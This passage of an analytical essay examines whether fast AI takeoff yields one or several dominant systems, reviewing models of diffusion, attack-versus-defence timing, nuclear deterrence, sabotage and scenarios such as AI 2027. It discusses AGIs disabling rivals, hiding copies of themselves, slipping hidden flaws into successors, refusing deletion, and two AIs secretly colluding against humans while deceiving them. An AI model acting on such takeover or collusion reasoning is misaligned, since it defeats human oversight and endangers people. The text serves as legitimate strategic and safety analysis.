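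He still thought a single company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, but he gave no calculation for this. In the example above, a 30% share would add 150 private ideas a year, and the leader would need more than nine years to get from 100 to 1,500. A takeoff of a few years would therefore be enough only if the leader's research also sped up relative to everyone else's, or if the necessary hoard was much smaller.

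### Does diffusion speed up too?

The correction applies fully if everything speeds up equally. Suppose research, publishing, hiring, copying and spying all become ten times faster. The world goes through the same events in a tenth of the time. If no country could get thirty years ahead before, no project can get three years ahead now, and a single winner is no more likely than it was.

At the other extreme, only AI research speeds up, and ideas take as long to spread as before. If a rival learns about each advance a year late, it is still a year behind after the speed-up, but that year now contains ten times as much progress. This makes a single winner much more likely.

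A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that the real speed-up might be uneven in this way, because leaks, theft and spying depend partly on social processes that AI may not accelerate as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter and said he had something similar in mind when he wrote the original argument. He was unsure whether it would make up for the shrinking time lead, but thought a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely with AI than in earlier periods of rapid progress.

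Some kinds of diffusion may speed up because AI systems could read every new paper on the day it appears, and might work out a rival's method from a few hints. Other kinds could stay slow. A spy may need months to get a job in the right team, and stolen code could be out of date by the time the thieves understand it, unless their own AI explains it quickly. The leader might also avoid choosing between money and secrecy by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google lets anyone use its search engine without publishing the ranking algorithm.

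Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a model that can represent both extremes. Gan, an economist, built it to study agreements to pause AI development, but it also applies to a race. The second project's speed has two parts:

speed = *a* + *δG*,

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A project that is further behind has more to copy, so it gains more from diffusion. If the leader moves at a steady speed *v*, the gap settles at

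*G** = (*v* − *a*)/*δ*.

At that point both projects move at the same speed, and the second is (1 − *a*/*v*)/*δ* months behind. So if research speeds up by the same factor for both projects and diffusion does not, the gap grows but the lag in months stays the same. If diffusion also speeds up by that factor, the gap stays the same and the lag shrinks.

In the table's example, the second project's own research is a fifth as fast as the leader's. The table measures ability in doublings, so a gap of two doublings means the leader is four times as capable.

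| | Leader's ability doubles every | Diffusion closes, per month | Second project's lag | Leader's ability relative to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 4 months | 10% of the gap | 8 months | 4 times |
| Only research is 4 times faster | 1 month | 10% of the gap | 8 months | 256 times |
| Research and diffusion are 4 times faster | 1 month | 40% of the gap | 2 months | 4 times |

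At the same research speed, the leader ends up either 4 or 256 times as capable as its rival, depending only on whether diffusion keeps up with research. The speed of AI progress alone therefore doesn't determine how large the leader's advantage will be.

The gap also takes time to grow. If research suddenly becomes four times faster and diffusion stays at 10%, the leader is about 26 times as capable after six months, so a takeoff that lasted only six months would end before the gap reached 256 times.

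Nobody knows the rate of diffusion between AI projects. Gan infers a rate from an AI Futures Project scenario in which the second country is about six months behind and would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's model, this implies that diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and initially provides 81% of the second country's progress. In a simpler version of the model, that share rises to 94% if the starting lag is four months and falls to 58% if it is eight. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, not as estimates of what countries can do.

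Catching up with a leader that has stopped takes longer than the six-month lag because diffusion slows as the second country gets closer and has less left to copy, so it has to rely on its own slower research. If it had kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months. Two rivals that are equally far behind today could therefore pose very different threats to a leader that slows down. Diffusion can only bring a project level with the leader, so a project needs its own research to overtake.

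Gan's simulation of a pause closely parallels Kokotajlo's correction. Both countries stop improving their AI, so the capability gap stays fixed, but their computing power continues to double every six months. The later the second country secretly restarts, the less time it needs to catch up. It needs twelve months if it restarts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it restarts after a year, and 5.7 months if it restarts after two.

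Chan and colleagues suggest that diffusion could help preserve checks on power during an intelligence explosion. How much it can help depends on how long the takeoff lasts. In the example where only research speeds up, suppose the leader also becomes more secretive, so that diffusion closes 5% of the gap each month instead of 10%. After six months, the leader is about 50 times as capable as its rival instead of 26 times. If the takeoff lasts long enough for the gap to level off, the leader is about 65,000 times as capable instead of 256 times. Secrecy therefore matters much more in a takeoff of several years than in one of a few months, when even a fairly open leader could get far ahead before its ideas spread.

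## When is a lead enough to shut out every rival?

To become the only dominant system, a leader must be able to disable its rivals before they can protect themselves, however far ahead it is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of that race, which they call the lag-attack-defence model. In its basic form, the length of the takeoff has no effect on whether one or two systems survive.

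### The lag-attack-defence model

The basic model has two AGIs. Each begins its takeoff when it comes into existence and finishes when it can act on its own goals and attack or defend. An attack permanently disempowers any rival without a defence in place, and a completed defence blocks every later attack. The first AGI always attacks and the second always defends.

Four lengths of time determine the outcome:

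- *TT* (takeoff time) is how long a takeoff lasts, which is the same for both AGIs.
- *LT* (lag time) is how long after the first takeoff begins the second one begins.
- *AT* (attack time) is how long the first AGI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- *DT* (defence time) is how long the second AGI needs after its takeoff to put a defence in place.

Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the attack comes at *TT* + *AT* and the defence is ready at *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. The first AGI wins if

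*TT* + *AT* < *LT* + *TT* + *DT*.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that takeoff time is "not causally relevant to polarity".

For example, suppose the lag is six months, the first AGI needs two months after its takeoff to attack, and the second needs one month after its own to build a defence. If takeoff lasts one month, the attack comes in month 3 and the defence would have been ready in month 8. If takeoff lasts ten years, the attack comes in month 122 and the defence would have been ready in month 127. The defence is five months late in both cases. In the second case, the two takeoffs overlap for nine and a half years. Under Bostrom's argument, this overlap is a reason to expect several dominant systems, but here it doesn't protect the second AGI.

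Under this condition, the second AGI survives only if attacking takes longer than defending by more than its lag behind the first. If attacking and defending take equally long, it would not survive even a one-day lag.

Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two ways to work with probabilities. For the first, you only need to judge which of the three remaining times is longest and which is shortest. If the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, the leader wins whatever the third value is. The probabilities below are their example for someone who expects a lag of months, attack and defence times of days, and a defence that takes about half as long as an attack.

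| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| *LT*, *AT*, *DT* | 0.70 | Yes |
| *LT*, *DT*, *AT* | 0.20 | Yes |
| *DT*, *AT*, *LT* | 0.01 | Yes |
| *DT*, *LT*, *AT* | 0.01 | Yes |
| *AT*, *LT*, *DT* | 0.04 | Depends on the values |
| *AT*, *DT*, *LT* | 0.04 | Depends on the values |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a minimum, because the leader can also win in the last two rows. For example, if an attack takes ten days, the lag is six days and a defence takes five, the attack finishes a day before the defence is ready.

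The second method assigns a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out two cases, in units that could be days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one system remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | About 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.003 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations. In the second case, the defence is ready twelve days before the attack on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is only about 4.4 days, so the attack almost never comes first. The result is very sensitive to the lag. With everything else unchanged, the leader's chance of winning is 50% with a lag of 27 days and 98% with a lag of 36 days, which is three weeks longer than in the second case. Wider distributions would be more realistic for something this uncertain, and they would make the change less abrupt.

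### When takeoffs take different amounts of time

Takeoff time cancels only because both takeoffs last equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that this could be false, for instance if the work of making an AI safe leaves it slightly less capable, and suggest giving each AGI its own times. If the leader's takeoff lasts *T*₁ and the second AGI's lasts *T*₂, the leader wins if

*AT* < (*LT* + *T*₂ − *T*₁) + *DT*.

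The part in brackets is the gap between the two finishing times, or the effective lag. Takeoff speed matters if it changes this gap.

A latecomer that copies the leader's methods could get through its takeoff faster. Suppose it starts four months late but needs only 80% as long as the leader, and that an attack takes two months and a defence takes one.

| Leader's takeoff | Effective lag | Attack comes in month | Defence is ready in month | Systems left |
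|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.8 months | 3 | 5.8 | One |
| 12 months | 1.6 months | 14 | 14.6 | One |
| 18 months | 0.4 months | 20 | 19.4 | Two |

The leader wins if takeoff lasts less than fifteen months. A longer takeoff gives the latecomer enough time to catch up and defend itself. This restores the familiar link between a fast takeoff and one dominant system.

The link reverses if the latecomer is slower than the leader. Suppose it takes 20% longer than the leader, perhaps because it has fewer chips, and an attack takes six months instead of two. Then two systems survive if takeoff lasts less than five months, but only one survives if it lasts longer. The direction of the effect depends on whether the second project saves more time by copying than it loses to its disadvantages.

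Theft is the most extreme way for a rival to shorten the leader's lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI companies' current security could not stop a state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If a rival steals the leader's finished system and gets it running two weeks later, the rival is effectively two weeks behind, whether the leader's takeoff lasted a month or a decade. But the rival also has to be good at using and improving the model. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney adds that China might be unable to compete with the United States even with the same models, because it has less computing power.

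### How a faster takeoff could still help the leader

Even if every takeoff lasts equally long, speed could matter by changing the other times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that an AGI that is very advanced when it finishes its takeoff will need less time both to attack and to defend. If both times become *k* times shorter and the lag stays the same, the leader wins if

*AT* − *DT* < *k* × *LT*.

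If both sides work *k* times as fast, the same lag matters *k* times as much. In the paper's second case, an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, so the attack usually comes too late. If both sides work twice as fast, an attack takes 15 days and a defence 1.5, so the leader's attack finishes a day and a half before the second AGI's defence is ready. But if the lag also halves, the second AGI survives as before. Speed therefore helps the leader only if it shortens attacks more than it shortens the lag.

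A discontinuity could lengthen the lag itself. If ability grows in unpredictable jumps, the second project might take a long time to make the jump the first has made.

The basic model also ignores how capable the two AGIs are when they fight. An attack that arrives a day before the defence always succeeds, and one that arrives a day after always fails. Bostrom had argued that a takeoff which accelerates near its end helps the leader by increasing the distance between the projects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree, because distance has no effect in their model, but they accept that it would if the chance of victory depended on relative strength. Economists who study conflict often use formulas of this kind, such as

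chance that the leader wins = *C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*),

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the resources or capabilities of the two sides and *m* is how strongly an advantage counts.

Speed matters a lot in this version. If *m* is 1, a project with a four-month lead has a 56% chance of winning if ability doubles every year and a 94% chance if it doubles every month. If *m* is only a quarter, the 94% falls to 67%. Nobody has measured *m* for conflicts between AIs. The ratio could also be the wrong measure, since another common formula uses the difference between the two sides' strengths.

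### Costs, uncertainty and extra rivals

An AGI might not attack just because it could win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend the model so that each AGI compares the expected value of its options. If *p* is the leader's estimate of its chance of victory, it attacks when

*p* > (value of not attacking − value of a failed attack) / (value of victory − value of a failed attack).

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and leaving its rival alone is worth 50. If a failed attack would only lose the leader some trade, an outcome worth 40, it attacks whenever its chance of victory is above about 17%. If the rival would retaliate so severely that failure is worth −1,000, the leader attacks only when that chance is above about 95%.

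Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in most cases unless failing would do it great harm, because a rival left alone might interfere with it or eventually overtake it. They also let each AGI attack, defend or do neither. The second AGI can win by attacking only if *AT* + *LT* < *DT*, so that its attack arrives before the leader could have built a defence. They think this option changes little, because the second AGI would probably be attacked first and the leader has little to gain from defending. By their reasoning, even a failed attack leaves the leader about as well off as a successful defence. This no longer holds if the rival can retaliate with something like nuclear weapons.

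Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacking less attractive. Suppose two AGIs know they are six months apart but not which one is ahead, and that an attack takes one month and a defence takes two weeks. An AGI that knew it was ahead would be sure to win, but one that thinks it has a 50% chance of being ahead has only a 50% chance of winning. Its rival may also already be preparing an attack, which gives it a reason to build a defence first.

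Having more rivals also makes it harder for the leader to shut them all out, because the outcome is multipolar if the attack on even one of them fails. The leader has to satisfy the condition *AT* < *LT* + *DT* for each rival, and may have to divide its resources between several attacks. If it has a 90% chance of disabling any one rival, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, its chance of disabling nine is about 39%. The attacks might not be independent, though, because if all nine rivals run on the same kind of chip or software, one flaw could let the leader disable them all.

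The model leaves out bargaining, which is usually less destructive than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states sometimes fight anyway because they have private information they want to misrepresent, or because they can't trust each other to keep agreements. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both reasons apply to AGIs. If the second AGI gives something up to avoid an attack, the leader becomes stronger and still has a reason to attack later. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies the same reasoning to governments and sees a significant risk of war before either side has superintelligence. A leader that gained enough from trade might keep its word, and several systems would then remain.

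### Which attacks are fast enough?

Whether attacking takes less time than defending depends on the kind of attack. For computer security, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use an argument that more effort by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99% chance that the attacker finds one that the defender has not fixed. If both sides find all 100, the defender can fix them all, leaving the attacker none to use.

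AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that few attacks would be fast enough to defeat a close rival. He takes the point of view of an AI that has just finished improving itself and has to turn its intelligence into power before its competitors finish too.

A cyberattack is the quickest way to shut out a rival. The leader could hack into a competing laboratory and delete its models, or secretly add small errors that ruin its training. Millidge thinks cyber defence generally has the advantage, especially with AI security engineers, but suspects a superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

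The leader could also use a biological weapon against a rival's staff. He thinks preparing one might take weeks or months. The leader would have to work in secret, while the defenders could work openly with AI nearly as good as the leader's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are less optimistic about defence and think attackers have a strong advantage in both bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* describes the case for deliberately shifting that balance towards defence by making vaccines and treatments widely available and giving security staff the best AI tools.

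Gaining political power would usually take too long because elections are years apart, and Millidge expects that buying up all the talent and chips would too. He thinks propaganda, poisoned training data or convincing fake research papers might work within a few months, though he has little evidence about how well they would work.

His other main condition is that the leader's ability doubles in much less time than its lead over the next project. A new model currently takes three to six months to train, so a project with a six-month lead would complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rival reached the point where the leader began. He also expects limited supplies of chips and electricity to slow each round.

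If no AI wins quickly, Millidge expects the weaker ones to form a coalition against the strongest. He compares them to players in multiplayer strategy games, which often settle into two coalitions of roughly equal strength. He admits that alliances form more easily in games than they did in history, because players can communicate instantly and mostly care about winning. An AI that grew extremely fast could win before the alliances formed.

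Millidge concludes that a future with many powerful AIs is more likely, but calls his argument highly speculative. He may be relying too much on how AI companies work today. An AI that could learn new skills without being retrained, or improve the software around its model, might go through many rounds of improvement in a few months. His argument is strongest for close races between projects that retrain large models, and applies much less to a project with a lead of several years.

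### From intelligence to physical power

Disabling a rival might require new weapons or factories, and these could take much longer to produce than the software improvements that made the leader superintelligent. Ajeya Cotra therefore proposes, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, measuring takeoff speed by physical technology. She asks how much progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all the scientists' intellectual work, counted in years of progress at the old human pace.

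Cotra thinks the leading country would probably be able to impose its will on everyone else if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons. For six months to bring even a hundred years of progress, technology would have to advance 200 times as fast as before. On the fast view she describes, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology barely changes, and then invents in months or even days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, progress can speed up this much only after machines have also automated the physical work of making chips and other hardware, so the change takes years. Many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster.

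Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt that technology would speed up so much. He models research as a search through hypotheses, some useful and some not. A more intelligent agent is more likely to choose a useful hypothesis, but testing one takes as long for every agent. If an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β*, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

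*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

When useful hypotheses are very rare, *r* is close to zero and one agent's speed advantage over another approaches the ratio of their *β* values. An agent with a *β* of 0.9 is then at most nine times as fast as one with a *β* of 0.1.

In Luuk's simulations, the more intelligent agent's advantage reached a factor of 8.9 in the physical scenario. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in a digital scenario where each test was a hundred times faster. Requiring approval for some steps cut the advantage in the digital scenario from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8.

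The ninefold limit comes from the values Luuk chose for the two agents, and he assumes a fixed testing time. A superintelligence might run thousands of tests in parallel, design tests that reveal more, or replace some tests with simulations. Luuk treats purely digital attacks as an exception because trial and error is fast there. He also recognises that an AI might already know enough to use existing dangerous systems without inventing anything.

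Slow physical work protects rivals only if it delays the attack more than the defence. If both require two years of laboratory work, the delays cancel and the leader still wins because of its head start. But a new weapon might take two years to build, while a rival could protect itself within weeks by moving copies of its AI to hidden data centres.

### Nuclear deterrence

A state that already has nuclear weapons can threaten to retaliate against any attempt to disarm it, so a leader in the AI race that wants to remove that state's AI by force has to defeat the weapons first. This threat protects the AIs of different nuclear powers from each other but not those of two companies in the same country, so deterrence alone might leave one dominant system per nuclear power.

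In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discuss three ways AI could overcome this defence. An attacker could destroy every enemy weapon at once, cut the communications that leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the enemy launches.

The first would require near certainty. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.95% chance against each one.

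Submarines are hard to find because radar hardly works through seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and underwater drones to pick out faint signals, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines. Mobile launchers on land look more vulnerable, because AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find them in satellite images, but Lalwani points to cheap countermeasures such as decoys and netting over roads. Nobody can rehearse the real attack, so a president might reasonably doubt an AI that claimed to have found every submarine and launcher.

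Communications may be easier to attack, since a deep bunker cannot protect the networks that connect it to the weapons. Delaney replies that a state can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. He also thinks that swarms of tiny drones sent to block missile launchers would probably miss enough launchers for dozens of warheads to survive.

Experts disagree about whether these obstacles would stop a superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues take seriously the possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could not hide. Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end nuclear states'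 vulnerability to each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarises his view as being that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

Takeoff speed matters because countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. A fast takeoff could leave a state's weapons vulnerable before it has responded. The state might not even notice the threat if the leader is only using AI to analyse intelligence it already collects. A slow build-up of ocean sensors and missile defences would be much easier to see. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) lists an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability among the conditions for a decisive advantage, and adds that rivals who saw it coming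 could interfere.

But the leader's armed forces would also need time to test and adopt new technology, which limits how quickly a state could use a sudden breakthrough. An AI acting for itself would have fewer institutions to slow it down. It might also be harder to deter with threats of retaliation than a government is, particularly if it had hidden copies of itself in several countries.

### Sabotaging the leader

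Rivals can also try to stop the leader before it shuts them out. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any state that tries to dominate the world through AI to face sabotage. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with spying and then covertly damage training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supplies, first with cyberattacks and then perhaps with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

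They argue that the leader could not easily protect itself. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

In the lag-attack-defence model, sabotage lengthens the leader's takeoff and shortens the effective lag by the same amount. If the second project is four months behind and sabotage delays the leader by six months, the second project finishes first, unless the leader sabotages it in return.

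Delaney estimates the chance that this would work if the United States were ahead and China wanted to stop it. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%.

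He expects sabotage to be most likely at intermediate speeds. If takeoff is too fast, China may not notice in time. If it is too slow, China may expect to keep up by copying or stealing American models and see no need to attack. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China both a reason to act and enough time to do it. The fastest takeoffs are then even more likely to end with one dominant system, but a takeoff of a year or two is harder to win than its speed alone would suggest.

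Critics doubt that states would carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Delaney replies that a threat can deter without a clear red line. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but it still has reason to be careful. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes a more basic objection, that the advantage of being first is so large that states will rush to deploy an unfinished AGI instead of waiting in a stand-off.

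Nuclear deterrence also makes sabotage harder. A lagging state's nuclear weapons would protect it from a dominant AI, but the leader's nuclear weapons protect its data centres from missile attack. Cyberattacks and covert damage carry less risk of nuclear war, so they may be the lagging state's best chance of slowing the leader, though its hackers and spies would face the leader's increasingly capable AI.

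## Can a fast takeoff leave several dominant systems?

Bostrom's argument assumes that the leading project starts its takeoff well ahead of its rivals, keeps its advances to itself, and can finish without much help from the rest of the economy. If any of these assumptions is false, even a takeoff lasting a few months might leave several systems in power.

### When everyone gets the breakthrough

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "flash economy" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, a company launches a digital currency and wants as many people as possible to trade in it. On the same day, it releases free software that can negotiate deals in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that do business without human managers.

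In one fast-takeoff scenario, five decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. They buy computing power to improve their bargaining, and many start their own AI research. By day 150, they have deals with almost every major company. Early in the second year, one DAO gets every nuclear power to disarm, using armed drones to pressure some of their leaders.

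Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the other two, but they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three conical sectors to avoid conflict. Each fortifies its own sector in case of a future war.

In this scenario, several systems survive because the breakthrough spreads faster than anyone can exploit it. The DAOs appear within weeks of each other but need about a year to overpower governments. The scenario contradicts the assumption that the leader's advances stay private.

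That is believable for the company in the story, which profits from other people's transactions. A company whose AI was mainly useful for building a better AI would have much less reason to give it away. Free software also doesn't give everyone the same computing power, so some DAOs would probably still get ahead of others. In Critch's story, only three of the dozens of DAOs end up dividing the planet.

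The final agreement is harder to believe. Each factory produces five more every day until its resources run out. If the old factories keep working, the total multiplies by six each day, so a DAO with one day's head start has six times as many factories as its rival. A leader growing that quickly would agree to share only if an attack seemed likely to fail or to lose it more than the extra territory was worth. If it keeps to the agreement, though, it only fills its own sector sooner, and the others can catch up once it runs out of room.

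Critch takes no position on exactly how fast this could happen, but he suggests that self-copying factories are more likely to appear with several competing agents than with one, because competition selects for whoever produces things fastest. If so, having several systems could help cause fast growth.

### Two projects close together

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American and a Chinese AI take off a few months apart.

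The fictional American company OpenBrain has a superhuman AI programmer by March 2027. By December, it has an AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, was about six months behind in mid-2026, but China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. By August, DeepCent is two months behind, with half of OpenBrain's computing power. China then loses its last spy in OpenBrain, and by November the lag has grown to three months.

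The lag is therefore shorter than the nine-month takeoff, and the two projects overlap. This contradicts Bostrom's premise that the leader finishes before anyone else starts. A lag of a few months is easy to believe, but it might not be short enough for the projects to overlap if takeoff is faster. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. At five times the speed, a year's progress would take about ten weeks, and a rival two or three months behind would hardly have begun when the leader finished.

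Even at the scenario's speed, the capability gap is large. In September 2027, OpenBrain makes about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead equals more than eight years of such progress. By mid-2028, its latest model, Agent-5, is far beyond human geniuses in every field. The Chinese model DeepCent-2 was only "mildly superhuman" at the start of that year.

Gatlen asks in *AI 2027 Response* why DeepCent remains a serious rival when the other American companies drop out of the story. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had defended its focus on one American company by saying that a small lead would become a big gap in capabilities. The same reasoning should apply to DeepCent.

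Gatlen expects several American companies to keep competing. They could learn from OpenBrain's released models and perhaps from its papers and staff, and they have enough political influence to stop the government from favouring one of them. Top researchers are also scarce, which should keep any one company from getting far ahead. This scarcity matters much less once AIs do the research. In the scenario, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027.

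One possible answer is that DeepCent has a state to protect it. American cyberattacks fail to seriously damage its main data centre, which China has cut off from outside networks. Gatlen also points out that a weaker AI could still do a lot of harm, for example by getting China to bomb American data centres.

A lead in intelligence may also take a long time to become a lead in weapons. In 2028, both AIs direct the building of robot factories. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that an independent robot economy would double in about a year, or somewhat faster if it could trade with humans. If both sides' robot economies double yearly, a three-month lead makes the leader's only 19% larger. So Agent-5 could be far ahead in software but only slightly ahead in the number of drones it can build, though its drones would probably be better designed.

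In 2028, the two AIs secretly agree to support each other's interests against the humans, while each persuades its own country's military to arm against the other country. In 2029, they propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The humans believe it will serve both countries, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and it has no rival.

So the race ending has two systems for a year or more after OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, but only one after the deal.

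### Growth that needs a whole economy

Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that no single design would make a huge difference. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a fast takeoff with many more systems. An "em" is a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and works as that person would. Ems can be copied like any other software, so the supply of workers can grow as fast as factories can build computers.

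Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks or months, based partly on how growth has sped up before. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging and every thousand years under farming, and has doubled every fifteen years since industrialisation. Another speed-up of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months.

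In Hanson's scenario, many ems and firms compete throughout, because none can grow this fast alone. An em needs a computer, electricity, cooling and someone to pay for its work. A firm that invents a better computer does best by selling it, which helps its customers grow too. The scenario therefore conflicts with the premise that one project can take off while everyone else stands still.

In such an economy, a firm takes over only if it grows faster than everyone else, however fast the economy as a whole is growing. Suppose a firm starts with 1% of the economy and the rest doubles every 30 days. If the firm doubles every 25 days, it needs about two years and nine months to reach half of the total, which is longer than the calendar year or two that Hanson thinks the whole age of ems might last. If it doubles every 15 days, it gets there in less than seven months. Hanson's outcome therefore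 requires that no firm can grow at twice the normal rate for long.

That seems plausible for ems, though nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Ems could run much faster than people, but redesigning one might be almost as hard as redesigning a brain. It is less plausible for the AI that companies are building today, which they can improve directly. In *AI 2027*, the AI researchers that drive the takeoff are 300,000 copies of one model, running inside one company at about 50 times human speed. They need chips and electricity from outside, but they don't have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow.

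Even if a takeoff needs a whole economy, a single system could still control that economy. In the race ending, the robot factories depend at first on supplies from ordinary businesses, yet a single AI centrally plans each country's new industrial zones. Hanson's scenario therefore requires ownership to stay divided, in addition to a takeoff that needs the whole economy.

How many dominant systems an em economy would have is unclear. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. If all the copies of one person worked for the same goals, they would count as a single system, but copies with different jobs and memories might want different things. Competitors could also drive any group of copies out of business, so there might be no dominant system at all. Hanson's scenario is a counterexample to the claim that a fast takeoff leads to one dominant system, but it isn't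 a clear case of several.

### Do the rivals stay separate?

The main objection to all these scenarios is that they would not last, because the systems would either fight until one won or merge to avoid fighting.

The flash economy is vulnerable to the first possibility, because only the DAOs' defences keep their agreement in place. If one DAO finds an attack that works before the others can respond, it no longer has to respect the border. Even if the chance of this were 5% a year, the agreement would have only a 50% chance of lasting about fourteen years, and less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. The takeoff would still have left three dominant systems, but we could infer little from that about who would rule a hundred years later.

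The second possibility requires a bargain that neither side can break, and *AI 2027* describes a way to make one. An AI that has learned how to give a successor any goals it likes can build one whose goal is to carry out a treaty. The two sides design this successor together and gradually install it on all their hardware. A side that breaks the deal after replacing 30% of its own systems has to fight that 30% as well as everything its rival controls.

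For equally strong rivals, that is enough to make cheating a bad idea from the start. A stronger leader can still win by cheating early in the replacement. Suppose the leader is twice as strong as its rival and strengths simply add up. If it cheats after replacing 10% of its systems, it has 1.8 units of strength against 1.2 and wins. After 30%, it has 1.4 against 1.6 and loses. The break-even point is 25%. The weaker side is still no worse off than before the deal, when the leader could have attacked with all of its systems. Its position keeps improving as the replacement continues, provided the new AI is loyal to the treaty.

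Gatlen doubts that the weaker side could check this. If Agent-5 is far more intelligent than DeepCent's AI, it might hide a flaw in the successor that only Agent-5 could find. Gatlen compares the problem to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and so won't pay full price for any. To cover the risk of a hidden flaw, DeepCent's AI might ask for a share so large that Agent-5 would refuse.

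The two AIs would also have to combine their values. Gatlen gives a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them accurately, but calls this figure intuition. A treaty that divided up resources might avoid much of this work, because the new AI would need to know what each side owned without fully understanding what each side wanted.

Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose a fight would give Agent-5 a 40% chance of taking control and DeepCent's AI a 10% chance, with a 50% chance that both are destroyed. They could each double their chances by agreeing to a draw that only one of them survives, Agent-5 with 80% probability and DeepCent's AI with 20%. But the loser would have a strong reason to refuse deletion, and if the AIs had a way to enforce the result, they could probably use it to enforce a division of resources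 too.

A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), starts with more rivals. Three American companies are within a month of each other, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. Humans quickly reduce the number. In October 2027, two of the American companies merge, and in November the president forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to the merged company.

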